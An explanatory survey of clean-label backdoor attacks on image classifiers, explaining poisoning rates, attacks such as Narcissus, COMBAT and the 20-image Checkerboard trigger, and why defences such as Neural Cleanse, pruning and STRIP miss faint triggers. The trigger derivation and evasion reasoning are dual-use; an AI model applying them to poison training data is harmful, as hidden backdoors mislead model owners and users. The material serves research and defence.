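# Clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks that claim to survive many defences, and how keyed backdoors differ

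## What is a clean-label backdoor attack?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model or its training data so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when an input contains a trigger. The trigger is a change to the input, such as a small pattern in a picture or a turn of phrase in a text. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters training examples but each one keeps its correct label, so someone who compares the examples with their labels will find no mistakes. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

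CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, frogs and trucks. Its training set has 50,000 pictures, 5,000 per class. During training, the classifier predicts the class of each picture, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction is, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make the model classify any picture as a bird, which is then the target class. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a black-and-white pattern three pixels wide in one corner, and arranges for the model to associate it with birds. The trained model still classifies an ordinary truck correctly, but it classifies a truck with the trigger as a bird. Anyone who discovers this pattern can use it, whereas a keyed backdoor also requires a secret that only the attacker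 holds.

Two numbers describe how well the attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. It has to stay high, or the model's owner will notice. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test pictures, from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

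ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f is the model, T adds the trigger to the picture x, y is the picture's true class and t is the target class. The condition after the bar is easy to overlook. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey, give the formula without it. On a test set with ten equal classes, a flawless model with no backdoor at all would score 10% by their version, because a tenth of the pictures are birds already.

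### Counting a small budget

The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker altered. If the attacker alters 20 bird pictures in CIFAR-10, the poisoning rate is 20/50,000, or 0.04%. The same 20 pictures are 20/5,000, or 0.4%, of the target class. Both percentages appear in the literature, and on CIFAR-10 they differ by a factor of ten. When Turner and colleagues report poisoning 1.5%, they mean 1.5% of one class, which is 75 pictures, or 0.15% of the training set.

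The more classes a data set has, the more the poisoning rate for the whole data set understates the share of the target class that is poisoned. A clean-label attacker can only use pictures that already belong to the target class, so the overall rate can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, or 1% on a data set with a hundred equal classes. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.4% for 520 poisoned pictures in IN-100, a hundred-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. If the classes are of equal size, that is about 40% of the target class. Whether an attacker could realistically poison that much of a class depends on how the victim collects data. One contributor might well supply 40% of the pictures of a rare object or of one person's face, but is unlikely to supply 40% of the pictures of dogs.

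### Three ways to treat the labels

In the original backdoor attack, called dirty-label, the attacker takes a picture of a truck, for example, adds the trigger and changes the label to "bird". This works very well. When Turner and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10, 75 altered pictures were enough. But the wrong labels can expose the attack. In a separate test, they poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training pictures, trained a second classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures, and used it to rank the training set by how badly each picture fitted its label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned pictures, some of them plainly mislabelled, so a person checking those 300 could have caught the attack.

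In a clean-label attack, the attacker slightly changes pictures of birds by adding the trigger but keeps the label "bird".

In a label-only, or "clean-image", attack, by contrast, the attacker changes some training labels but no images. In the procedure described in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker falsely labels a subset of the training images as the target class, and later activates the backdoor with a slightly modified image or with an unmodified one that happens to have the right properties. The trigger is thus a feature the chosen images already share, such as a certain background or colouring. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use an image-generating network to search for natural features that a model will learn from very few relabelled examples, and they report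 a loss of clean accuracy below one percentage point. Despite the similar name, a clean-image attack is not a clean-label attack. Every poisoned example is mislabelled, so a careful check of the labels could in principle expose it.

### Why a correct label makes the trigger harder to learn

When a poisoned picture of a truck is labelled "bird", nothing in the truck helps the model predict that label. The corner pattern does, and it is the same in every poisoned picture, so learning it is the easiest way to reduce the loss. If the poisoned picture shows a bird instead, the beak and wings already predict the label. The model learns to recognise them from thousands of untouched bird pictures, which also lowers its loss on the poisoned ones and leaves little pressure to learn the corner pattern.

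A simple trigger with correct labels works only if the attacker poisons a large share of the target class. Turner and colleagues tried the ordinary corner pattern with correct labels only. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class (1,250 pictures), the ASR passed 50% for just one of the ten target classes. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) puts the share needed for this naive version at around 70%. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) poisoned 5% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, which is half of the target class, and got an ASR of 5.49%. The threshold evidently varies with the set-up and the class.

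An attacker can push the model to rely on the trigger by making the rest of the picture less informative. Turner and colleagues did this with adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier. The altered picture still looks like a bird to a person, but a model has trouble recognising it, so the trigger becomes the more useful clue. With 75 such pictures, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Throughout training, the model's loss on the poisoned pictures was low with the trigger present but stayed high when they removed it, which shows that the model was relying on the trigger. When they poisoned all 5,000 pictures of a class, the model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified ordinary pictures of that class.

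Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give some independent support from text classifiers, using film reviews and hate-speech data. They did not make any example harder to classify, but put the trigger in examples that a stand-in model misclassified or classified with low confidence. This raised the ASR well above that of random selection, with little or no loss of clean accuracy, as one would expect if the trigger competes with the rest of the content.

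The other response is to keep the picture recognisable and design a trigger that is easier to learn. Most later clean-label attacks do this.

### Early history

The attacks in this part are older ones that newer work uses mainly as baselines. The earliest is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a traffic-sign detector to read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The detector misread more than 90% of the stickered stop signs, as well as a real stop sign near their office on which they had put a yellow Post-it note. Their attack was dirty-label, meaning that the poisoned training images had false labels. Accounts differ on who first made a backdoor attack without false labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) credits Alberti and colleagues, who changed a single pixel in every training image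 of the target class, while Huynh and colleagues credit the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. In Narcissus (2022), Zeng and colleagues optimised the trigger to point towards the interior of the target class, in effect concentrating the features the model already associated with that class, and they needed training data from that class only. COMBAT (2024) alternated between training a trigger generator and training a surrogate model, which the attacker uses in place of the model the victim will train.

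Huynh and colleagues compared several of these attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ASR with 2,500 poisoned images (5%) | ASR with 25 poisoned images (0.05%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets trigger, labels kept correct | 5.49% | 0.79% |
| Label-consistent | 65.69% | 0.79% |
| Narcissus | 89.09% | 47.86% |
| COMBAT | 97.73% | 72.31% |

Huynh and colleagues, who made this comparison, also designed the winning attack. Zeng and colleagues normally strengthen the Narcissus trigger at test time, but Huynh and colleagues turned this off to keep conditions equal, which puts Narcissus at a disadvantage. Some triggers are also allowed different strengths in the two columns. Still, the drop from left to right shows how hard the small-budget case was before the recent attacks.

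### What the attacker controls

A data-poisoning attacker can alter some of the training data but nothing else. The victim chooses the model, trains it and may inspect the data beforehand. For example, the attacker could contribute pictures to a shared collection or post them where a scraper will find them. Attackers can differ in what they know. The label-consistent attack requires pictures from every class to compute its perturbations, while Narcissus requires pictures from the target class and some loosely related public images.

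A supply-chain attacker can change the training data, the training settings or the weights before handing over the finished model. Gu and colleagues assumed this stronger position. Their victim outsources the training or downloads a ready-made model, and can only test its accuracy on held-out pictures, a test that a backdoored model passes. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, DFBA, which rewires a single neuron in each layer except the last, without any training.

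Correct labels help a data-poisoning attacker most, because the victim holds the training data and can inspect it, whereas the victim of a supply-chain attack usually never sees it. An attack can still be both clean-label and supply-chain. Xu, Liu and colleagues present their attack, Grond, as a supply-chain attack because it repeatedly prunes the model's weights while the backdoor forms. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) lists Grond under clean-label attacks because its poisoned pictures keep their labels. Both descriptions are accurate, but the clean-label description doesn't imply that someone who only slips a few pictures into a data set could achieve what Grond achieves, because that person doesn't control the pruning.

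### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Nearly every new attack comes with a claim to be stealthy, and the word covers at least three properties.

The plainest kind of stealth is a trigger that people cannot see. Researchers usually enforce this with a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. A budget of 10/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 10. The budget may apply only to the training images. Turner and colleagues used a faint trigger in the training set and a fully visible one at test time. Wherever the faint trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) above 20%, the visible one raised it to nearly 100%. This suits an attacker who expects people to inspect only the training data, because the trigger is hard to see there even though it is obvious in use.

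A trigger that no one can see may still stand out in the model's internal features. Each layer of the network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the list just before the output serves as a summary of what the model has detected. If the summaries of triggered trucks form a separate cluster from those of real birds, a defender can use them to tell the two apart. WaNet, a dirty-label attack that slightly warps the image, has a nearly invisible trigger but still produces separable features. Xu, Liu and colleagues conjecture that this happens because a fainter trigger needs a stronger internal response to work.

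The backdoor may also show in the weights. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign model that activated only when the sticker was present. A defender who can locate such neurons can remove them. To be stealthy in this sense, an attack has to spread the backdoor over many neurons that the model also uses on clean inputs.

Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the others. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks on four image data sets and found no family of attacks that left only small traces in all three places. The clean-label family left large traces in the images, low to mixed traces in the features and small ones in the weights. But that family had only two members, Narcissus and Grond, and Xu, Liu and colleagues designed Grond specifically to leave little trace in the weights, so the pattern may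 not hold for clean-label attacks in general. Tajalli and colleagues also warn that evading a defence doesn't prove an attack left no trace, since each defence relies on an assumption about where the trace will be. An attack can also appear to leave little trace because it failed. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, Grond's ASR was 1.81%.

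## What does each kind of defence look for?

A defender who suspects a backdoor in the bird classifier can examine the finished model to decide whether it has one, or search the training set for poisoned pictures. Once the model is in use, they can check every incoming picture and reject those with a trigger. They can also alter the model so that the trigger stops working, even if they never learn what the trigger was. Each of these tasks has its own measure of success. A method that detects backdoored models may leave the backdoor in place, and a defender may remove a backdoor without ever learning whether there was one.

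### Searching for the trigger

The usual way to check a trained model for a backdoor is trigger inversion, a search for a small change that makes the model assign many different pictures to one class. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class. Getting a model to classify trucks, frogs and ships as birds normally takes a large change to each picture, but if the model has a backdoor for the bird class, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

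Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as the possible target and looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. Using a set of clean pictures, the search minimises

loss(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

where t is the class under test, |m| is the sum of all the mask values and λ sets how much that sum counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures end up in class t. The result is one candidate trigger per class, whose size is |m|. A patch of three by three pixels that completely covers what is underneath has a size of 9.

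Even a model with no backdoor yields a candidate for every class, so what matters is whether one candidate is much smaller than the rest. To measure this, Neural Cleanse takes the median M of the sizes, the distance of each size from M, and the median of those distances. That last number is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a single extreme value hardly affects:

MAD = median of |sᵢ − M|

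anomaly index of class i = |sᵢ − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its candidate is smaller than the median.

The sizes below are invented. In the first pair of columns, the trigger is the three-by-three corner patch and the target class is "bird". In the second pair, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture.

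| Class | Size (corner patch) | Index | Size (faint pattern) | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird (target) | 9 | **4.05** | 80 | 0.38 |
| Cat | 58 | 0.90 | 58 | 1.48 |
| Dog | 61 | 0.71 | 61 | 1.22 |
| Frog | 66 | 0.39 | 66 | 0.80 |
| Deer | 70 | 0.13 | 70 | 0.46 |
| Ship | 74 | 0.13 | 74 | 0.13 |
| Horse | 77 | 0.32 | 77 | 0.13 |
| Aeroplane | 82 | 0.64 | 82 | 0.55 |
| Car | 88 | 1.03 | 88 | 1.05 |
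| Truck | 95 | 1.48 | 95 | 1.64 |

With the patch, the median size is 72, halfway between 70 and 74. The distances from the median, in order, are 2, 2, 5, 6, 10, 11, 14, 16, 23 and 63, so the MAD is 10.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 15.57, and the index for "bird" is 63/15.57, or 4.05. Any candidate smaller than about 41 would have had an index above the threshold.

### Why a faint pattern escapes

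Now suppose the trigger makes every pixel lighter or darker by 10/255. To shift a mid-grey pixel that far, the mask has to blend in about 8% of pure white or black. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the mask's total size is about 80 (1,024 × 0.08). The median is now 75.5 and the MAD is 8, so "bird" has an index of only 0.38, and its mask is larger than the median. Mask size is a sum over all pixels, so a pattern that nobody can see may count as a large trigger.

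The size penalty also steers the search away from such patterns. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIP-Inspector* that methods of this type tend to push a few pixels to extreme values, so they cannot reconstruct a trigger that is faint everywhere.

The search may still detect a faint trigger, because the model may respond to only part of the pattern. On two face-recognition models, Wang and colleagues found candidate triggers for the target class that were about six and eleven times smaller than the real ones. If part of the faint pattern were enough to activate the backdoor, the search could find that part and flag the class.

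Wang and colleagues found that a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, brought the index below 2 on a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, so their method missed it. On a face model with 1,283 classes, they could detect squares covering up to 39% of the picture because clean classes there needed larger changes. Detection also failed when more than eight of the 43 traffic signs were target classes, because the infected classes no longer stood out from the rest. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) add in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that a search for one universal trigger cannot recover triggers that differ from picture to picture.

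*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BTI-DBF, a later method that starts with the model's internal features. BTI-DBF first looks for a set of features that is enough to classify clean pictures correctly, while the remaining features classify them badly. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the remaining features change as much as possible and the first set hardly changes. This avoids a separate search for every class, but it assumes that the backdoor and the ordinary classes use different features.

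The first step can go wrong even when that is true. *BAN* (2024) shows that the original formula lets the method put every feature in the useful set, which leaves none for the backdoor. The result also depends on the kind of trigger. In an example from *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered the patch of a BadNets attack, but for Blended, which mixes a second image into the whole picture, it produced a pattern quite unlike the real one.

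### Looking for unusual pictures

A defender who has the training set can look for poisoned pictures directly. Many methods compare the model's internal features for pictures with the same label, on the assumption that poisoned pictures differ from clean ones. Older tests such as SCAn and SPECTRE also assume that the features follow a normal distribution, but Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features did not.

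Their own method, Beatrix, looks at which features are active together. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the lists of activations for two features, the method computes

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ·aⱼₖ

for every pair, which gives a table known as a Gram matrix. It also computes versions from higher powers of the activations. From clean pictures of each class it learns the normal range of these values, and it flags a picture whose values fall far outside the range for its predicted class. A truck with a trigger may count as a bird, but its combination of active features will probably be one that real birds rarely produce. Against triggers that differ from picture to picture, Beatrix reached an F1 score, which combines the share of triggered pictures found with the share of correct flags, of 91.1%. The best earlier method reached 36.9%.

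Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix to check incoming pictures, although other researchers also run it on training sets. This difference matters for clean-label attacks because a poisoned training picture is a real bird with a small addition and has mostly bird features, while a truck picture with the trigger added at test time still shows a truck. An attacker can also defeat Beatrix by choosing a trigger that activates the target class's own features.

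Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) instead relies on how fast the model learns each picture. In a dirty-label attack, the trigger is such an easy clue that the loss on poisoned pictures drops early. ABL keeps the loss on each picture from falling far below a set level, isolates the pictures whose loss falls anyway, and then trains the model to unlearn them. Correct labels weaken this signal because the model can learn a poisoned bird much as it learns any other bird, so the loss may not fall noticeably sooner.

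PoisonSpot (2025) tracks provenance by recording how each training picture changes the model's weights, then uses the record to score suspicious pictures. It can catch a picture that looks normal and has the right label if the picture's effect on the weights is unusual. It assumes that poisoned pictures influence the weights in a measurably different way from clean ones. An attack would break this assumption if its pictures changed the weights in much the same way as ordinary pictures of the target class.

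Many of these data-cleaning methods also assume that the classes are of similar size. According to *RPP* (2026), an imbalanced training set makes attacks easier and makes existing detectors miss more poisoned pictures and flag more clean ones.

### Removing the backdoor

Pruning switches off neurons that appear to serve the backdoor. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, then trains the remaining network a little further. ANP adds small, deliberately harmful noise to the weights, on the assumption that neurons involved in a backdoor will cause errors first. CLP uses only the weights. For each channel (a group of neurons that detects one feature across the picture), it calculates how strongly a small change in the input could alter the output, then removes channels with unusually high values.

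All three methods work best when a few distinctive neurons carry the backdoor. Grond prunes repeatedly during training, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons, so a defender who prunes later finds few that stand out. Even an ordinary backdoor can be hard to remove by pruning. In the traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues found that the 1% of neurons most involved were enough to make the trigger work, but they had to remove about 30% to stop it. This was because other neurons could also activate the backdoor. Removing that many lowered clean accuracy by five percentage points.

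The alternative is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a short time. Clean pictures alone may achieve little, since none contains the trigger and nothing penalises the model for responding to it. In four models with BadNets backdoors, the ASR was still above 93% after Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned them on clean pictures. Newer methods therefore add pressure of some kind, as Xu, Liu and colleagues describe:

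- FT-SAM relies on a link between backdoor neurons and unusually large weights, and fine-tunes in a way that shrinks those weights. A backdoor that leaves the weights at normal sizes gives it little to correct.
- I-BAU searches for changes to the picture that mislead the model, trains the model to resist them, and repeats. It depends on the search covering changes similar to the real trigger, which may not hold for a trigger that warps the picture.
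- FST pushes the model's features away from their original state while keeping it accurate on clean pictures. It assumes that the backdoor and the ordinary classes rely on separate features, so that one can disappear without the other.

The experiments of Wang and colleagues also show that a defence can detect a backdoor without removing it. Neural Cleanse correctly flagged one of their face-recognition models, which had a backdoor that responded to a square in the corner. They then pruned 30% of the neurons, and the ASR of the trigger they had reconstructed fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who had only the reconstruction would have concluded that the repair had mostly succeeded. Fine-tuning on pictures with the reconstructed trigger and correct labels brought the real trigger's ASR down to 3.7%.

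With the traffic signs, the anomaly index could not identify any target class when every class was a target, but fine-tuning against all the candidate triggers cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

### Checking incoming pictures

STRIP lays other pictures over the incoming one and measures how much the predictions vary, using entropy, which is low when they agree. An ordinary picture of a truck should get different predictions when mixed with a frog and then with a ship. If the prediction is "bird" every time, the picture probably contains a trigger that survives the mixing. As Ma and colleagues explain, the method fails if the trigger works only on the picture the attacker made it for. Mixing may also weaken a faint trigger enough to help it avoid detection. If the overlay averages two pictures, a shift of 10/255 becomes 5/255.

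Scale-up multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, assuming that a backdoor prediction is more stable than an ordinary one. The test works well on a black-and-white patch, because multiplication leaves black at 0 and white at the maximum of 255. But a faint pattern that alternates between 110 and 130 disappears when tripled, because the values become 330 and 390 and the picture format caps both at 255. In a dark area the same multiplication would strengthen the pattern, so the result depends on the picture.

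IBD-PSC enlarges some of the model's weights instead of the pixel values. It relies on predictions for triggered pictures staying confident while predictions for other pictures become unstable. An attack could defeat it by making the model respond no more strongly to the trigger than to a real picture of the target class.

### What the defender needs

Some defences are unavailable to a particular victim, however well they work.

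| Defence | Task | What the defender needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF | Judge the model | Weights, clean pictures |
| Beatrix | Block triggered pictures, name the target class | Weights, clean pictures |
| ABL | Find poisoned pictures and unlearn them | Training set, control of training |
| PoisonSpot | Find poisoned pictures | Training set, control of training |
| Fine-Pruning, ANP | Remove the backdoor | Weights, clean pictures |
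| CLP | Remove the backdoor | Weights |
| FT-SAM, I-BAU, FST | Remove the backdoor | Weights, clean pictures |
| STRIP | Block triggered pictures | Ability to query the model, clean pictures |
| Scale-up | Block triggered pictures | Ability to query the model |
| IBD-PSC | Block triggered pictures | Weights, clean pictures |

Someone who uses a model over the internet can apply only STRIP or Scale-up. Someone who downloads the weights can also inspect and repair the model, but cannot use ABL or PoisonSpot without the training set. The victim of a data-poisoning attack has the most options if they can find clean pictures they trust, but a sample from the same scraped collection may itself contain poison.

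### Stronger defences from 2026

Jindal and colleagues changed trigger inversion to look for faint patterns. Their method, CLIP-Inspector, checks CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, after an outside company has adapted it by training a small extra network. For each class, it searches for a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 4/255 and makes unrelated pictures fall into that class, with no penalty on how many pixels change. A class looks suspicious if the search succeeds easily and the pattern works on most pictures.

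The method classified 47 of 50 models correctly. Its AUROC, the chance that a backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, was 0.973. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, which is no better than guessing. Jindal and colleagues tested four attacks in which the attacker controlled the training, namely BadCLIP, Blended, WaNet and SIBA. Only BadCLIP was designed for this kind of model, and its budget of 4/255 was exactly the limit of the search, so its result may overstate how well the method works.

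Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, look for the target class without first reconstructing the trigger. For each class, they train a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, to favour that class. They reason that if a backdoor already leads to that class, a small change in line with the existing weights will be enough. They do this once with clean pictures and once with pictures synthesised from the model. The two runs gave the same class for 69.7% of the backdoored models, and that class was the real target in 98.4% of those cases. When the runs disagreed, the method kept a short list, which contained the target 63.0% of the time.

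Those figures come from 89 models with BadNets, Blended or WaNet backdoors, all dirty-label with a poisoning rate of 20%. Arazzi and Nocera have a separate procedure for clean-label attacks. It groups the candidate classes and tests a suspicion by trying to remove the backdoor. The high success rate for dirty-label models is weak evidence of how well that procedure works.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest test for finding poisoned pictures among these newer defences. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and keeps 30 trusted pictures per class. For each suspect picture, SCR finds the weighted average of the trusted pictures' features that is closest to the suspect picture's features, and subtracts it. The remainder is the part that clean pictures of the class cannot explain. SCR then checks whether many of these remainders point in the same direction and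 uses the MAD to compare the strength of that common shift across classes. It flags individual pictures only in classes that stand out. SCR therefore assumes that the poisoned pictures share a common shift and that there is one target class.

Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks, four clean-label (COMBAT, SIG, BAAT and label-consistent) and eight dirty-label (BadNets, WaNet, Blended, Adap-Blend, SSBA, TaCT, FTrojan and BPP). On average, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned pictures on each of three data sets and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. After they removed the flagged pictures and retrained, the average ASR was below 1%. None of the eight detectors they compared with SCR was reliable throughout. One of them, Confusion Training, adds wrongly labelled clean pictures during training so that the model can easily fit only the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 it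 found every picture poisoned by BAAT, which edits a meaningful attribute of the image, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found none.

A small false-positive rate can still mean losing many clean pictures. For BAAT on CIFAR-10, SCR wrongly flagged 2.44% of the clean pictures, or about 1,200. Only the target class stood out in that test, so all of these came from that class and made up more than a quarter of its 4,500 clean pictures. The damage after retraining was modest, as accuracy on the target class averaged 92.95% across the attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.26% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned pictures.

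The evidence on clean-label attacks is narrower than the number of attacks suggests. Yang and colleagues tested only BAAT on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because the other three did not reach an ASR of 80% there. On CIFAR-10, the clean-label attack with the fewest poisoned pictures used 500, a tenth of the target class. *Checkerboard*, which shares five authors with SCR, reports an attack that uses only 20, but Yang and colleagues did not include it among the twelve they tested. A shift shared by so few pictures would be much harder to distinguish from normal variation within a class.

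## How can twenty correctly labelled images plant a backdoor?

Checkerboard, which Yang, Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a faint chessboard pattern to 20 images of the target class without changing their labels. Each pixel becomes lighter or darker by 10/255, and its neighbours above, below and to either side change in the opposite direction. With 20 such images, the attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.72% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy did not fall.

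Most earlier clean-label attackers first had to train a surrogate model or a trigger generator. Yang and colleagues compute their trigger from a formula, and the attacker needs to know only that the victim's model will classify ordinary photographs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DFB*, had already proposed a clean-label attack that needed neither the victim's data nor many poisoned images, but Yang and colleagues do not include it among the nine attacks they compare with their own.

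### Finding the pattern that stands out most

A correct label leaves the model little reason to learn the trigger, so the trigger has to be very easy to learn. Yang and colleagues assume that this is the case when pictures with the trigger are easy to separate from pictures without it. They measure separability with Fisher's criterion, a standard statistic for how well a weighted sum of the pixel values tells two groups apart:

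J(w) ∝ α²(wᵀδ)² / (2wᵀΣw)

Here δ is the pattern, with every entry between −1 and 1, α is the perturbation budget, and w holds the weights in the sum. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each pixel varies across natural pictures and how closely it varies with every other pixel. The top of the fraction measures how far the trigger shifts the weighted sum, and the bottom measures how much the sum varies between pictures anyway. With the best possible weights, the criterion becomes

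J(δ) ∝ α²δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The attacker wants the pattern that makes this as large as possible, which is the one that natural variation is least likely to produce.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, since neighbouring pixels in photographs usually look alike. If the trigger makes both pixels lighter, δ = (1, 1) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is about 1.05. If it makes one lighter and the other darker, δ = (1, −1) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 20. Both triggers change each pixel by the same amount, but the second stands out far more statistically, because pictures often differ in overall brightness but seldom in the contrast between two adjacent pixels.

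To get from two pixels to a whole picture, Yang and colleagues make two simplifications. They use the same pattern in the red, green and blue channels, so that it changes brightness and not colour. The formula alone might favour subtle colour shifts, but the first layers of an image classifier respond mainly to edges in brightness. They also avoid estimating Σ, which would require the victim's data. Instead they assume that only adjacent pixels depend on each other directly. If g is the brightness pattern, the task is then to maximise

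Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)²

over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, with every value between −1 and 1. No pair can contribute more than 4, and it contributes 4 only when one pixel is at +1 and the other at −1. On a chessboard, every square borders only squares of the other colour, so all the pairs can reach 4 at once. The best pattern is therefore a checkerboard of single pixels, gᵢⱼ = (−1)^(i+j), where i and j are the row and column.

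Yang and colleagues tested this choice by giving other patterns the same budget and the same 20 pictures. Random noise had an ASR of 0.64%, salt-and-pepper noise 4.15%, horizontal stripes 58.44%, vertical stripes 84.01% and the checkerboard 95.72%. The checkerboard won, but the formula does not explain the rest of the ranking. One-pixel stripes in either direction score half as much as the checkerboard, and noise that pushes each pixel fully up or down at random scores the same as the stripes on average. According to the formula, these patterns should have worked about equally well.

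Yang and colleagues conclude that the pattern must also have a regular structure that suits how a network processes images. Ordinary training may add to this effect, because it usually shifts images by a few pixels at random. A checkerboard shifted by one pixel is the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped, whereas shifted noise no longer lines up with the original. The derivation is best treated as a good way to find a candidate pattern, with the experiment as evidence that the pattern works.

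### Results on four data sets

The victim's model in the main tests was ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, which detects small local patterns anywhere in a picture. Besides CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used IN-100, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes of 500 pictures each) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which they sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth). The table gives averages over five runs with a training budget of 10/255.

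| Data set | Poisoned pictures | Poisoning rate | ASR, trigger at 10/255 | ASR, trigger at 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 95.72% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 96.39% | 99.84% |
| CelebA | 20 | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 600 | 0.46% | 57.33% | 94.17% |

With a larger training budget of 16/255, poisoning 520 images (0.4%) gave an ASR of 83.76% on IN-100. Preparing the poisoned images took less than a tenth of a second on the other datasets and about two seconds on IN-100, where some of the learned attacks needed more than 100,000 seconds.

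The larger photographs are harder to poison because their fine texture, such as fur or grass, hides the checkerboard. When Yang and colleagues chose the 600 pictures at random, the ASR was 0.08%. They reached the 57.33% in the table by scoring every picture in the target class for edge strength and poisoning the 600 smoothest. The attacker therefore has to be able to alter those particular pictures, about 46% of the class, or contribute equally smooth ones.

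The attack's success also depends on the type of network. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images gave an ASR between 89% and 99% for all four convolutional networks that Yang and colleagues tried. They also tried ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. Its ASR was 35.77% with 20 poisoned images and 53.58% with 100. ViT-Small was also the least accurate model on clean images, at 83.72%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the backdoor more readily. Alternatively, the pattern may suit convolutional networks in particular. Testing a transformer with high clean accuracy would help to decide between these explanations, but training one usually takes far more data than CIFAR-10 provides.

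### A stronger trigger at test time

Many of the highest ASRs come from using a stronger trigger at test time than in training. With 100 poisoned images, the ASR on ViT-Small rose to 94.58% when the test trigger was twice as strong. On ResNet-18, 20 images with a trigger of only 4/255 gave an ASR of 95.92% when the test trigger was 10/255. A single image poisoned at 10/255 gave 99.15% when the test trigger was 20/255. The budget for the training images is therefore smaller than the change needed to activate the backdoor.

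The single-picture result needs a control, because a strong, regular pattern can mislead a model that has no backdoor and may push many pictures towards the same class. The main results table gives no ASR for the unpoisoned model, and the target was always class 0, which is "aeroplane" in CIFAR-10. If a clean model already classifies some checkerboarded trucks as aeroplanes at 20/255, the poisoned picture accounts for less of the ASR. Random selection failed on IN-100, which suggests that the pattern has no such effect there at 10/255, but that is a different data set and a weaker trigger.

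### How weak are the older attacks?

With 20 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10 and a pixel limit of 10/255, most of the nine older attacks hardly worked. Narcissus had an ASR of 0.53%, the label-consistent attack 0.57%, COMBAT 6.08% and GenBound, another attack with a bounded trigger, 10.18%. BAAT reached 34.99%, but it has no comparable limit. On IN-100, BAAT reached 93.4%, which was higher than Checkerboard at training strength, but it changed the pictures much more visibly.

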